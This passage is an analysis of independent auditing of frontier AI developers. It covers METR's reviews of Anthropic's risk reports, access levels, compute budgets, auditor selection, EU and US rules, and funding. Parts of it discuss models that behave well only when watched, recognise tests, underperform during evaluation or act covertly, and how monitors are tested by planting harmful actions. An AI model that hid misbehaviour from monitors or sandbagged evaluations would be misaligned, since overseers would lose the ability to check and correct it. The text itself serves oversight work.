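Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if developers accepted this argument. The first two points still seem right, because questioning a finished model cannot reveal who ignored an alarm three months earlier. Embedding helps less with the third. An embedded evaluator still has to work out whether the model is behaving well because someone is watching, and white-box methods are better suited to that problem.

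### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They published the review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, but had agreed to do it under older terms. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

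Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

So METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. The difference will matter more with each release, because a risk kept low by limited capabilities rises as those capabilities grow, whereas good safeguards might have kept it low for longer.

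#### What the public couldn't see

Anthropic published a redacted version of its report. This version omitted internal examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version were therefore likely to view the monitoring too favourably, whether or not Anthropic intended this.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers had to rely on METR to report this, and a company with the same rights could use them against a less favorable review.

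#### Which doubts could more access have settled?

The table lists four of the eight claims in Anthropic's case and, for each, what might have reduced a reviewer's doubts. These suggestions are based on the type of claim and don't come from METR.

| Anthropic's claim | What a reviewer would need | Could this settle the doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed) | A helpful-only version, fine-tuning, computing power and several weeks of engineers' time | Largely, for these models |
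| Safeguards are likely to prevent harm from known misalignment | Raw monitoring records, and permission to plant test cases | Largely |
| Severe hidden misalignment across most situations is very unlikely | Training records, earlier versions of the models and white-box access | Only in part, because models may recognise tests |
| The company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong | More specialists and more time, but little extra access | Only in part, because nobody can list what nobody has thought of |

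The monitoring claim would have been the easiest to check. If an auditor planted 100 harmful actions in ordinary-looking work and the monitors caught 90, the true detection rate for actions of that kind would be between about 83% and 94%. Two or three people might do this in a few weeks without needing the model's weights.

METR completed its earlier reviews with modest access. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's reviewers had internal documents, written answers and staff interviews, which is more than their colleagues had a year later. For its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and got answers to over two dozen questions.

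Using some non-public material, METR (2026) also found flaws in Anthropic's February case on automated research. The reviewers objected to a staff survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They accepted the company's conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests. They would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. A careful reader with access to the survey answers could find the counting error in an afternoon.

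### More access, but less for the public to read

On 5 November METR published two documents from a much deeper review of Anthropic. The reviewers had a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor would want to know about that disagreement with the company well before the next model arrives.

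The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, METR reports, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. The company said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a reasonable worry, since an account of how a company speeds up its research also shows competitors how to speed up theirs. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

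The contrast with October is awkward because the review with little access was published without redactions, while the one with deep access had most of its best evidence redacted. Deeper access will often lead to more redaction, because auditors will see more of what a company has good reason to hide.

The new terms do limit the damage. Anthropic can no longer veto publication, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A regulator with the full text could at least check whether the redactions hid trade secrets or bad news.

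### How much confidence does an audit deserve?

There are two similar-looking scales for describing audits. Charnock and colleagues grade what the auditor receives:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capability or when the decision to release depends on the results.

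The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues read the Code's references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes as access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, but regulators may read them differently.

Brundage and colleagues use AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The table's last column gives their assessment in January 2026.

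| Level | How far the auditor relies on the company | What the auditor examines | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, and their proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Less | More non-public information and a broader range of company-level risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Much less, with few assumptions taken for granted | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
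| AAL-4 | So little that the auditor can rule out significant deception | The same, with methods that would expose a dishonest company | Not yet feasible |

The method for checking a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model might differ by level. At AAL-1, an auditor might accept the company's figure. At AAL-2, they might read the logs and interview the engineers, and at AAL-3, they might compare the logs with hardware records and electricity bills. At AAL-4, they would have to show that the company had no undisclosed machines. Each level takes longer than the one before, and AAL-4 may require equipment that nobody has built yet.

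METR's November assessment could plausibly qualify as AAL-2, because the reviewers saw a lot of non-public information and relied less on the company's statements than they had in October. However, AAL-2 also calls for a more holistic assessment of company-level risks, and this one concerned the automation of research. METR's spring pilot looked at company practices at four developers, but again for one kind of risk. Both are probably too narrow for AAL-2. The October review is AAL-1 at most, because the reviewers relied on a single document written by the company.

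### Days before release

Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Other evaluators have had no access before a release, and a few have had more than 20 working days. The assessment window for METR's four-company pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and the results came out in May. AISI assessed 30 models in two years, by Hurel and colleagues' count, or about one every three and a half weeks.

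A short window limits the work that even a large team can do. The lowest expert estimate for an intensive model test was ten person-months, or about 210 working days. The number of people needed is

staff = working days of labour ÷ working days of access

which gives 42 people for a five-day window and about 11 for a 20-day one. In practice 42 people would get in each other's way, and some steps have to wait for others. If the scoring program has a fault, as with the stray dollar sign in the Beam tests, a team with four weeks can fix it and run the test again. A team with four days may have to publish what it has.

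Besides practising on open-weight models, auditors can save time by preparing on the developer's previous model. They can also ask for early versions during training, as long as they repeat the most important tests on the final version. A longer window delays the release, and a developer may object to that. Early access avoids much of the delay because the auditors work while the company is still training the model.

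### Computing power

Evaluators usually disclose how much time they had, but seldom how much computing power. This makes a negative result hard to interpret, because evaluators who report "we found no dangerous behaviour" may have made 50 attempts or 50,000.

A rough calculation shows why the budget matters. If an auditor runs a test n times and never sees a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate above p, they need

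runs ≈ 3 ÷ p
cost ≈ runs × cost per run
time ≈ runs × hours per run ÷ runs at once

For illustration, suppose each run is a task that takes an AI agent six hours and costs $20, and the developer allows 25 runs at a time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs | Cost | Time at 25 runs at once | Time at 250 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $6,000 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $60,000 | 30 days | 3 days |
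| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $6 million | Over 8 years | 10 months |

With five days and 25 runs at once, the auditor could finish 500 runs and rule out failure rates above 0.6%. The limit here is the number of simultaneous runs. Raising it for a week costs the developer little, but auditors can easily forget to negotiate it. Almost no one could complete the runs in the last row, so auditors have to look for very rare failures in usage data or with white-box methods.

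If the developer provides test runs for free, an auditor may worry that criticising the developer will reduce its next allowance. The developer can also see every test question run on its own servers, and some could end up in training data unless the contract forbids it. The safest arrangement is to fix the budget in writing before the audit, have someone other than the developer pay where possible, and state the budget in the published report.

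Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Together that is an average of at least $400 million a year, nearly five times AISI's budget at $1.30 to the pound. However, neither company has promised a specific amount of computing power to any audit, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work. Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

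### The case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. A trained model is a file, and a company can't take back a stolen copy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Governments also worry about hostile states, which might find it easier to break into a small non-profit than into a large AI company.

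Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after consulting 39 experts. They list seven security risks of outside access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the audit ends. Google supported the project, which didn't cover access by government regulators. The list is still useful because the remedy depends on which risk a developer has in mind.

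| The developer's worry | A reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | Keep the weights on the developer's servers and let auditors run analyses through a controlled interface | The auditor has to trust that the interface leads to the right model |
| Someone uses word probabilities to work out the model's size or design | Cap the number of queries and log them | Some tests become less precise |
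| A tester misuses a helpful-only model | Named users, full logs and accounts that expire | A misuser's questions may look like a tester's |
| An auditor carries secrets to a competitor | Non-disclosure agreements and on-site reading rooms | People can't forget what they have learned |
| A hostile state learns the model's weaknesses | Security clearances and a redacted public report | The public has to take more on trust |

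An auditor can request activations or a fine-tuning run and receive the results while the weights stay where they are, which answers much of the case against white-box access. For extra protection, a "secure enclave" uses special hardware to run an analysis without either side seeing the other's data. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools are still inefficient for very large computations, and that secure enclaves require everyone to be online at the same time. For now, a locked-down computer in the developer's office is more practical.

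Charnock and colleagues also address the complaint that giving auditors access takes up the developer's staff time. They suggest standard procedures, to avoid negotiating each audit from scratch, and a single liaison at the company. They think leaks are unlikely and that methods from other industries can probably manage the risk. This may be too optimistic about model weights. A bank doesn't risk losing the whole bank when it lets an auditor read its accounts, but a single theft of a frontier model could do more harm than many audits prevent. The argument is much more convincing for documents, interviews and black-box tests, where the possible loss is smaller and the auditor often learns more.

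### Granting access in stages

Hurel and colleagues draw on established security principles such as least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires, and for a limited time. Applied to the 12-person biological-risk team described earlier, staged access might look like this:

| Stage | Who has access | What they use | When to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | Everyone | An open-weight model, to build and practise the tests | When the tests work |
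| Weeks 1–2 | Biologists, engineers and safeguards tester | The model with and without safeguards, in a sealed environment | If results are near a threshold, or the model seems to be underperforming |
| Weeks 3–4 | Two engineers, on site | Activations and fine-tuning through the developer's interface | If white-box results conflict with the earlier ones |
| Weeks 1–4, in parallel | Lead auditor and biosecurity analyst | Internal documents, monitoring records and staff interviews | If documents and interviews disagree |
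| Final week | One engineer and one biologist | The version the company will release | Accounts close when the report is finished |

Only two of the 12 people get access to the model's internals, and only in the developer's building. The developer can grant the first stages of access quickly because they carry less risk, but the auditor must give a reason for the later ones. Both sides should agree in advance on what would justify deeper access. Otherwise the developer can call every request for it unnecessary, and the auditor can call every odd result suspicious.

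Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's new arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported. AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, requires enough technical access for whatever the evaluators are assessing. If the developer refuses the third stage, a good team can still write an honest report. The auditors should name the refusal and withdraw any claim that depended on that access. For example, they could write, "We found no dangerous ability, and the company did not let us fine-tune the model." This is a weaker finding than the team wanted, but it is still useful to readers.

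## Dividing the work between public bodies, private auditors and developers

A developer can refuse to let a private firm fine-tune its model, but would find it harder to refuse a government with a legal right to that access. Who does an audit therefore partly determines what it can establish. Governments can audit models themselves, oversee private firms that do so, or let developers choose their own auditors.

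### Choosing an auditor in three steps

Stein and colleagues suggest making this choice separately for each kind of audit:

1. Judge the criticality. If the risks are severe and uncertain, the information is sensitive and claims are costly to verify, the audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. This depends on how many audits there will be and how rare the skills are.
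3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit those answers.

Under this logic, developers should pick their own auditors only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.

The logic comes from nine existing regimes, eight American and one European. In aviation, US officials help to write the rules, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors, because there are far too many devices for officials to test each one and a bad device does relatively little harm.

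Stein and colleagues' ratings of these industries depend on rough proxies, so they are safer to treat as informed judgements than as measurements. To rate how uncertain the risks were, they looked at the length of the relevant technical standards and the share still under development. That share was 8% for aviation and 37% for accounting, yet they rated aviation's risks as more uncertain, presumably because its standards run to about 3,450 pages and accounting's to 106. But a long standard could just as well mean that engineers understand the risks thoroughly.

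#### Three audits

| Audit | Criticality | Who has the resources | Suitable auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: exam-style questions put to the model through its normal interface | Fairly low. Software does most of the work, and the auditor needs little secret information | Many private firms, universities and developers | A private auditor under public oversight |
| Security audit | Medium. The methods are mature, but a list of unrepaired weaknesses is sensitive | A large profession of penetration testers | A private auditor under public oversight, or a public body if the concern is theft by a hostile state |
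| White-box test of whether a model can help build a weapon | High on all four factors | Very few people, some of them in government laboratories | A public body, or experts it appoints |

For the weapons test, Stein and colleagues imagine a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The developer's staff know the model best, and the officials can keep them from deciding the result.

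Who should do the work can also differ between the steps of a single audit. In the virology test of Beam, outside experts wrote the questions, and Reflection's own staff ran the test and decided what the score meant. It was reasonable for Reflection to run the test, since anyone can download Beam and repeat it, but deciding whether a score of 52% was alarming required much more independence.

The division of work can change over time. In several of the nine industries, public bodies learned from years of access, wrote more standardised guidelines and then let private auditors take over some of the work. A government could start by running weapons tests itself and hand the routine ones to private auditors later.

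#### What the nine cases can't show

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the cases show who audits, but not whether the audits work. They assume that a regime is effective when the auditor's characteristics fit the industry's conditions.

That assumption may not hold, because politicians often give a regulator more power after a disaster. Dangerous industries could therefore end up with more public auditing even if public auditors were no better than private ones. The three steps are a sensible checklist, but a government that follows them would be copying what other industries do without knowing how well it works.

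### The argument for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 for a private audit sector that includes both companies and non-profits. They don't trust developers to audit themselves, and they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. Their concern about governments is reasonable, given that the American public body has a budget of only $10 million a year.

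The proposal would also restrain the private auditors. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of confirming the company's. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms, could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the non-profit's standards.

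They also suggest ways to create demand for audits without a general audit law. For example, a government could require an audit before it buys a model for health care or defence. Insurers could require one as a condition of cover, though governments would first have to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude.

Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that would probably get some of this business, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This is a reason to take the safeguards as seriously as the case for growth, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

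The two papers agree that someone other than the developer should reach the audit's conclusions. Both would give a large role in governance and security audits to private auditors, whom a public authority could discipline. They differ mainly over the most sensitive tests of models. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved, whereas Brundage and colleagues would let private auditors see secret material on the developer's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements.

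Stein and colleagues have the stronger case on weapons. Judging whether a model's advice adds to what a terrorist group can already do may require classified intelligence, which an auditor can't get through a confidentiality agreement with the developer. The case for public auditors is weaker for other dangers. When METR, a non-profit, judged whether Anthropic's models were speeding up AI research, it needed state secrets much less than expertise in machine learning, which it had, and access to the company, which it could negotiate.

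### What rules and pledges require

#### Europe

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside audits. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models for each major risk, in addition to their own tests. These evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, skill and experience in testing models, and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, several times what Apollo Research and AISI had for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

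A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, such as one that has already been through the full process. The second is if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

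The second exemption is understandable, because the Code can't create experts. But it means the public, rather than the developer, bears the risk when auditors are scarce. A company that offers poor pay and awkward terms may well find no auditor, and could then use the exemption.

The AI Act goes further than the Code by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do it. This is close to what Stein and colleagues recommend for critical audits.

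#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach and also requires no audit.

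Hyperdimensional's AI policy essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* illustrates the weakness with a thought experiment. If the law made Walmart publish its accounts but auditors didn't exist, Walmart could comply by reporting an income figure that nobody could check. Disclosure laws still help, because a company takes a legal risk by publishing a false statement, but someone has to discover that the statement is false.

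A pending California bill would go further by stationing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: each company should have controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord has no legal force, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

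In December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. But as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire one on that day, receive the report in 2028 and still have kept its promise.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so an auditor who starts in early January will have no agreed minimum to check against. The auditor's job is unclear too. In September the outside auditor was to assess the company's controls, but according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor is to be hired "to monitor model safety", which is a different job and needs different people.

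Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could comply with audits of very different quality. The accord does leave these points open, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

| | What it requires | Who chooses the auditor | If the company doesn't comply |
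|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of each major risk, with two exemptions | The developer | The Commission can use its powers under the AI Act, including fines |
| SB 53 (California) | Disclosure of any use of outside evaluators | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same disclosure | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
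| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator, hired by 31 December 2026 | The developer | No legal penalty |

The developer chooses in every row. By Stein and colleagues' logic, that arrangement should be used only for well-understood risks and standardised tests, but the risks from frontier AI are not well understood or easy to test in a standard way.

### Evaluators inside the companies

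Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to make some of this compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve itself, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. In September, he had already proposed that companies voluntarily accept embedded evaluators, who would report incidents and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

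Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not play this role because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties would probably have to step aside.

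Gyges wrote a month before METR's new access began. Anthropic has since given up its veto over publication, which answers part of the objection about authority. The rest of the objection stands, because the company can still end the arrangement, and six METR employees are a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. The comparison with banks also counts against a voluntary arrangement, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

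Legislation could fix that, so the November proposal is stronger than the September one on the point Gyges criticised. A law could also change who the evaluators work for. In *send them in*, Leicht argues that a third-party organisation should keep people inside each lab at all times on the government's behalf, to read internal messages and logs and question executives. Like Apollo Research, Leicht thinks that tests of a finished model come too late. With six evaluators at each of six companies, this would take 36 people at a time, far fewer than a full programme of model audits would need.

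Other critics distrust the source of the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Both have reason to be wary of rules that the leading company drafts. But giving evaluators access to Anthropic's internal messages seems less likely to benefit Anthropic, unless smaller rivals had to pay for the same arrangement and couldn't afford it.

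The proposal met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Its prospects may improve in January, when the Democrats take control of Congress, but the White House could still resist, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

The harder problem may be practical. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework for regulating frontier AI gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the institutions that would do the assessing, most of which don't exist yet. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic responded to the same need by proposing a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Medical devices show what can happen when a law is in place before the assessors are, and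 the FAA's own history includes a notorious failure of delegation.

### Medical devices: too few certifiers

In 2017 the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, partly because a French company had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while holding a valid certificate. Private firms called notified bodies issue these certificates. Manufacturers choose and pay them, but governments must approve them first. The new rules required every notified body to seek approval again, and approvals came slowly. About 20 had been approved when the rules took effect in May 2021, and 36 by the start of 2023.

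Manufacturers had to replace their old certificates in the meantime. The European Commission counted 22,793 of these, most due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 new certificates. The notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, less than a third of the old total.

That forecast implies about 260 new certificates a month:

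(7,000 − 1,990) ÷ 19 months ≈ 264

At this rate, replacing all the old certificates would have taken until about the middle of 2029. This is a rough estimate, because some manufacturers would have withdrawn products and the notified bodies might have sped up. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Without the extension, hospitals could have lost devices with no known problems.

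The extension was probably right, but it also kept devices on sale for years under certificates from the system the EU had decided was too weak. An AI law with a fixed date and too few auditors would put governments in the same position, and they would be under even more pressure to grant an extension if the alternative were stopping the release of a popular model.

The White House accord avoids a queue because auditors need nobody's approval, so a shortage is more likely to lead to weak audits than late ones. Weak audits are worse in one respect, because only another expert can recognise them, whereas everyone can see a queue.

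A government can reduce both problems by approving auditors before it requires audits and by phasing in the requirement. It could start with the developers of the most capable models and extend the requirement to others only when the number of approved auditors reaches a stated level.

### The 737 MAX: work the regulator couldn't check

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

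The FAA allows large manufacturers to appoint some of their own employees to check designs on its behalf. An FAA office with about 45 staff supervised the roughly 1,500 people at Boeing who worked in this system. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. It also found that the office had too few specialists and that some of them had little experience.

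The software also changed during development. Boeing's safety assessment for the FAA described a system that could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. The version that flew could move it by 2.5 degrees at a time, and could do so repeatedly. Some FAA engineers did not learn of the change until after the first crash.

This history is a problem for the three-step logic, because aviation is one of Stein and colleagues' main examples of heavy public involvement. The FAA formally took part in every step, but Boeing's employees did much of the checking, and the FAA couldn't tell how well they had done it. Anyone who copies the aviation model for AI should therefore look at what officials do in practice as well as what the rules let them do.

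Delegation was still unavoidable. No regulator could employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and none will be able to run every test on every AI model. What the regulator can do is repeat some of the work. Suppose a developer reports 50 test results, five of them seriously wrong, and the public body picks r of the 50 at random to run again. The chance that it finds at least one of the bad ones is

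1 − C(45, r) ÷ C(50, r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Repeating ten tests gives a 69% chance, and repeating 20 gives 93%. Since the developer can't know in advance which tests the public body will pick, even the smaller sample should discourage careless work. This only helps if the public body has people who can run the tests and recognise a wrong result.

Repeating tests on the old version of MCAS would not have shown the FAA that the system had changed. An AI developer should therefore have to report any change that could affect a test result, and the auditor should compare the tested model with the released one.

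### Who pays, and who is left to choose from

The company under audit usually pays the auditor. This is quick and needs no new law, but it gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Short and colleagues' study of factory audits and a field experiment on auditors' pay in India both suggest that auditors paid this way are more lenient.

Anthropic states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This is a good rule, but one of its evaluators is Accenture, a consulting company that also makes money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models. A harsh report on those models could hurt Accenture's sales. The two companies may have ways to manage this, but the relationship resembles the mix of consulting and auditing that went wrong at Enron.

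#### A small pool

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid when there are few experts. These experts have often studied together, worked for the same companies and shared offices, and their next job may well be at a developer they now audit.

Suppose that each auditing organisation has a 50% chance of a serious conflict of interest with any given developer, independently of the others. If only four organisations can assess biological risk, there is a 31% chance that at most one of them is free to audit that developer. With 12 organisations, the chance falls to 0.3%. In reality, conflicts tend to cluster because the same few companies employ and fund much of the field, so the true chance would be higher in both cases.

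If only one auditor is eligible, the developer can't replace it, and the auditor knows this. The public body would also hesitate to punish the auditor for poor work, because no one could take over. Accounting has had a similar problem since Arthur Andersen's collapse left four firms to audit nearly all the largest companies.

A small pool also makes rotation difficult. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes replacing a company's assessors after a set period, as the UK requires for listed companies. Rotation limits friendships and dependence, but each new team has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. One compromise is to replace a third of the team each year. This keeps some of the knowledge, but does little to protect independence if the assessors' organisation as a whole depends on the developer.

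#### Pooled funds and public fees

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited developer | Available quickly | The auditor wants repeat business |
| A pooled industry fund | No single developer chooses or pays the auditor | Companies can stop contributing if it is voluntary |
| A compulsory public fee | Companies can't withdraw | Needs a law, and the public body may come to depend on the industry's income |
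| General taxation | No financial tie to the industry | Politicians can cut the budget |
| Philanthropy | No need to ask developers for money | Unpredictable and too small |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. They also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference.

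Six companies would together contribute $60 million to $300 million a year at those rates. At AISI's total spending per technical employee, the middle staffing estimate of 360 people would cost about $310 million, at $1.30 to the pound. The fund could therefore pay for most of a full audit programme if every contribution were near the top of the range, but only about a fifth if they were near the bottom.

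The fund would remove the direct payment, but contributors could still have influence. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first tranche of money. A large contributor that disliked an assessor's findings could threaten to leave, and the fund's managers might steer work towards less troublesome assessors without being told to. Stein and colleagues' preferred mix of public money and industry fees is less vulnerable to this pressure because companies would have to pay regardless of what the auditors found. It also fits their view that public bodies should carry out the most critical audits.

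Capital spending is a poor basis for a compulsory fee, though. Google and Meta build many of their own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, which mostly counts as the owner's capital spending. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore pay very different amounts. A fee based on the computing power used to train and run the models would avoid this. Developers already have to estimate training compute to know whether the rules in California and the EU apply to them, so part of the fee would be easy to calculate.

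## Keeping up as capabilities and model releases multiply

A fund or a fee might pay for this year's audits, but next year there will probably be more models to audit, more dangers to test for and more work in each test. These increases multiply:

yearly work = releases × capabilities assessed × person-months per assessment

"Capabilities" here includes social harms such as emotional dependence.

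Suppose an audit body has just enough staff for all its work this year. Over the next year, releases rise by 50%, the number of things to assess in each release by 25% and the effort per assessment by 40%. Together, these increases multiply the work by 2.625 (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.4). If the body hires 40% more people, it can do 53% of the work (1.4 ÷ 2.625). After a second year of the same growth in work and staff, it can do only 28%.

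| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| Staff | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Coverage | 100% | 53% | 28% | 15% |

A 40% rise in staff is large for a public body, but here it only offsets the rise in effort per assessment. To keep up by hiring alone, a body would have to grow from 100 people to about 690 in two years.

The growth rates are illustrative. Developers' published lists of dangers have hardly grown since 2023, and if the list didn't grow at all, coverage after two years would be 44% instead of 28%. But the example starts from full coverage, which neither AISI nor its American counterpart has.

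### Why each assessment takes more work

The best evidence on effort comes from METR's "time horizon", a measure of how long a task a model can complete. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the model the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading h as the time a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

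Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (about tenfold a year) and now reach up to 27 hours.

Longer tasks make the human comparison much more expensive. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks takes 60 hours if each task lasts one hour, and 1,620 hours if each lasts 27. The latter is about ten person-months, as much as the experts' lowest estimate for a whole intensive model test. METR calculates its human times from successful attempts only, so if half the people fail, an auditor who does the same has to pay for twice as many attempts.

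*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher's personal post, gives a similar estimate. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

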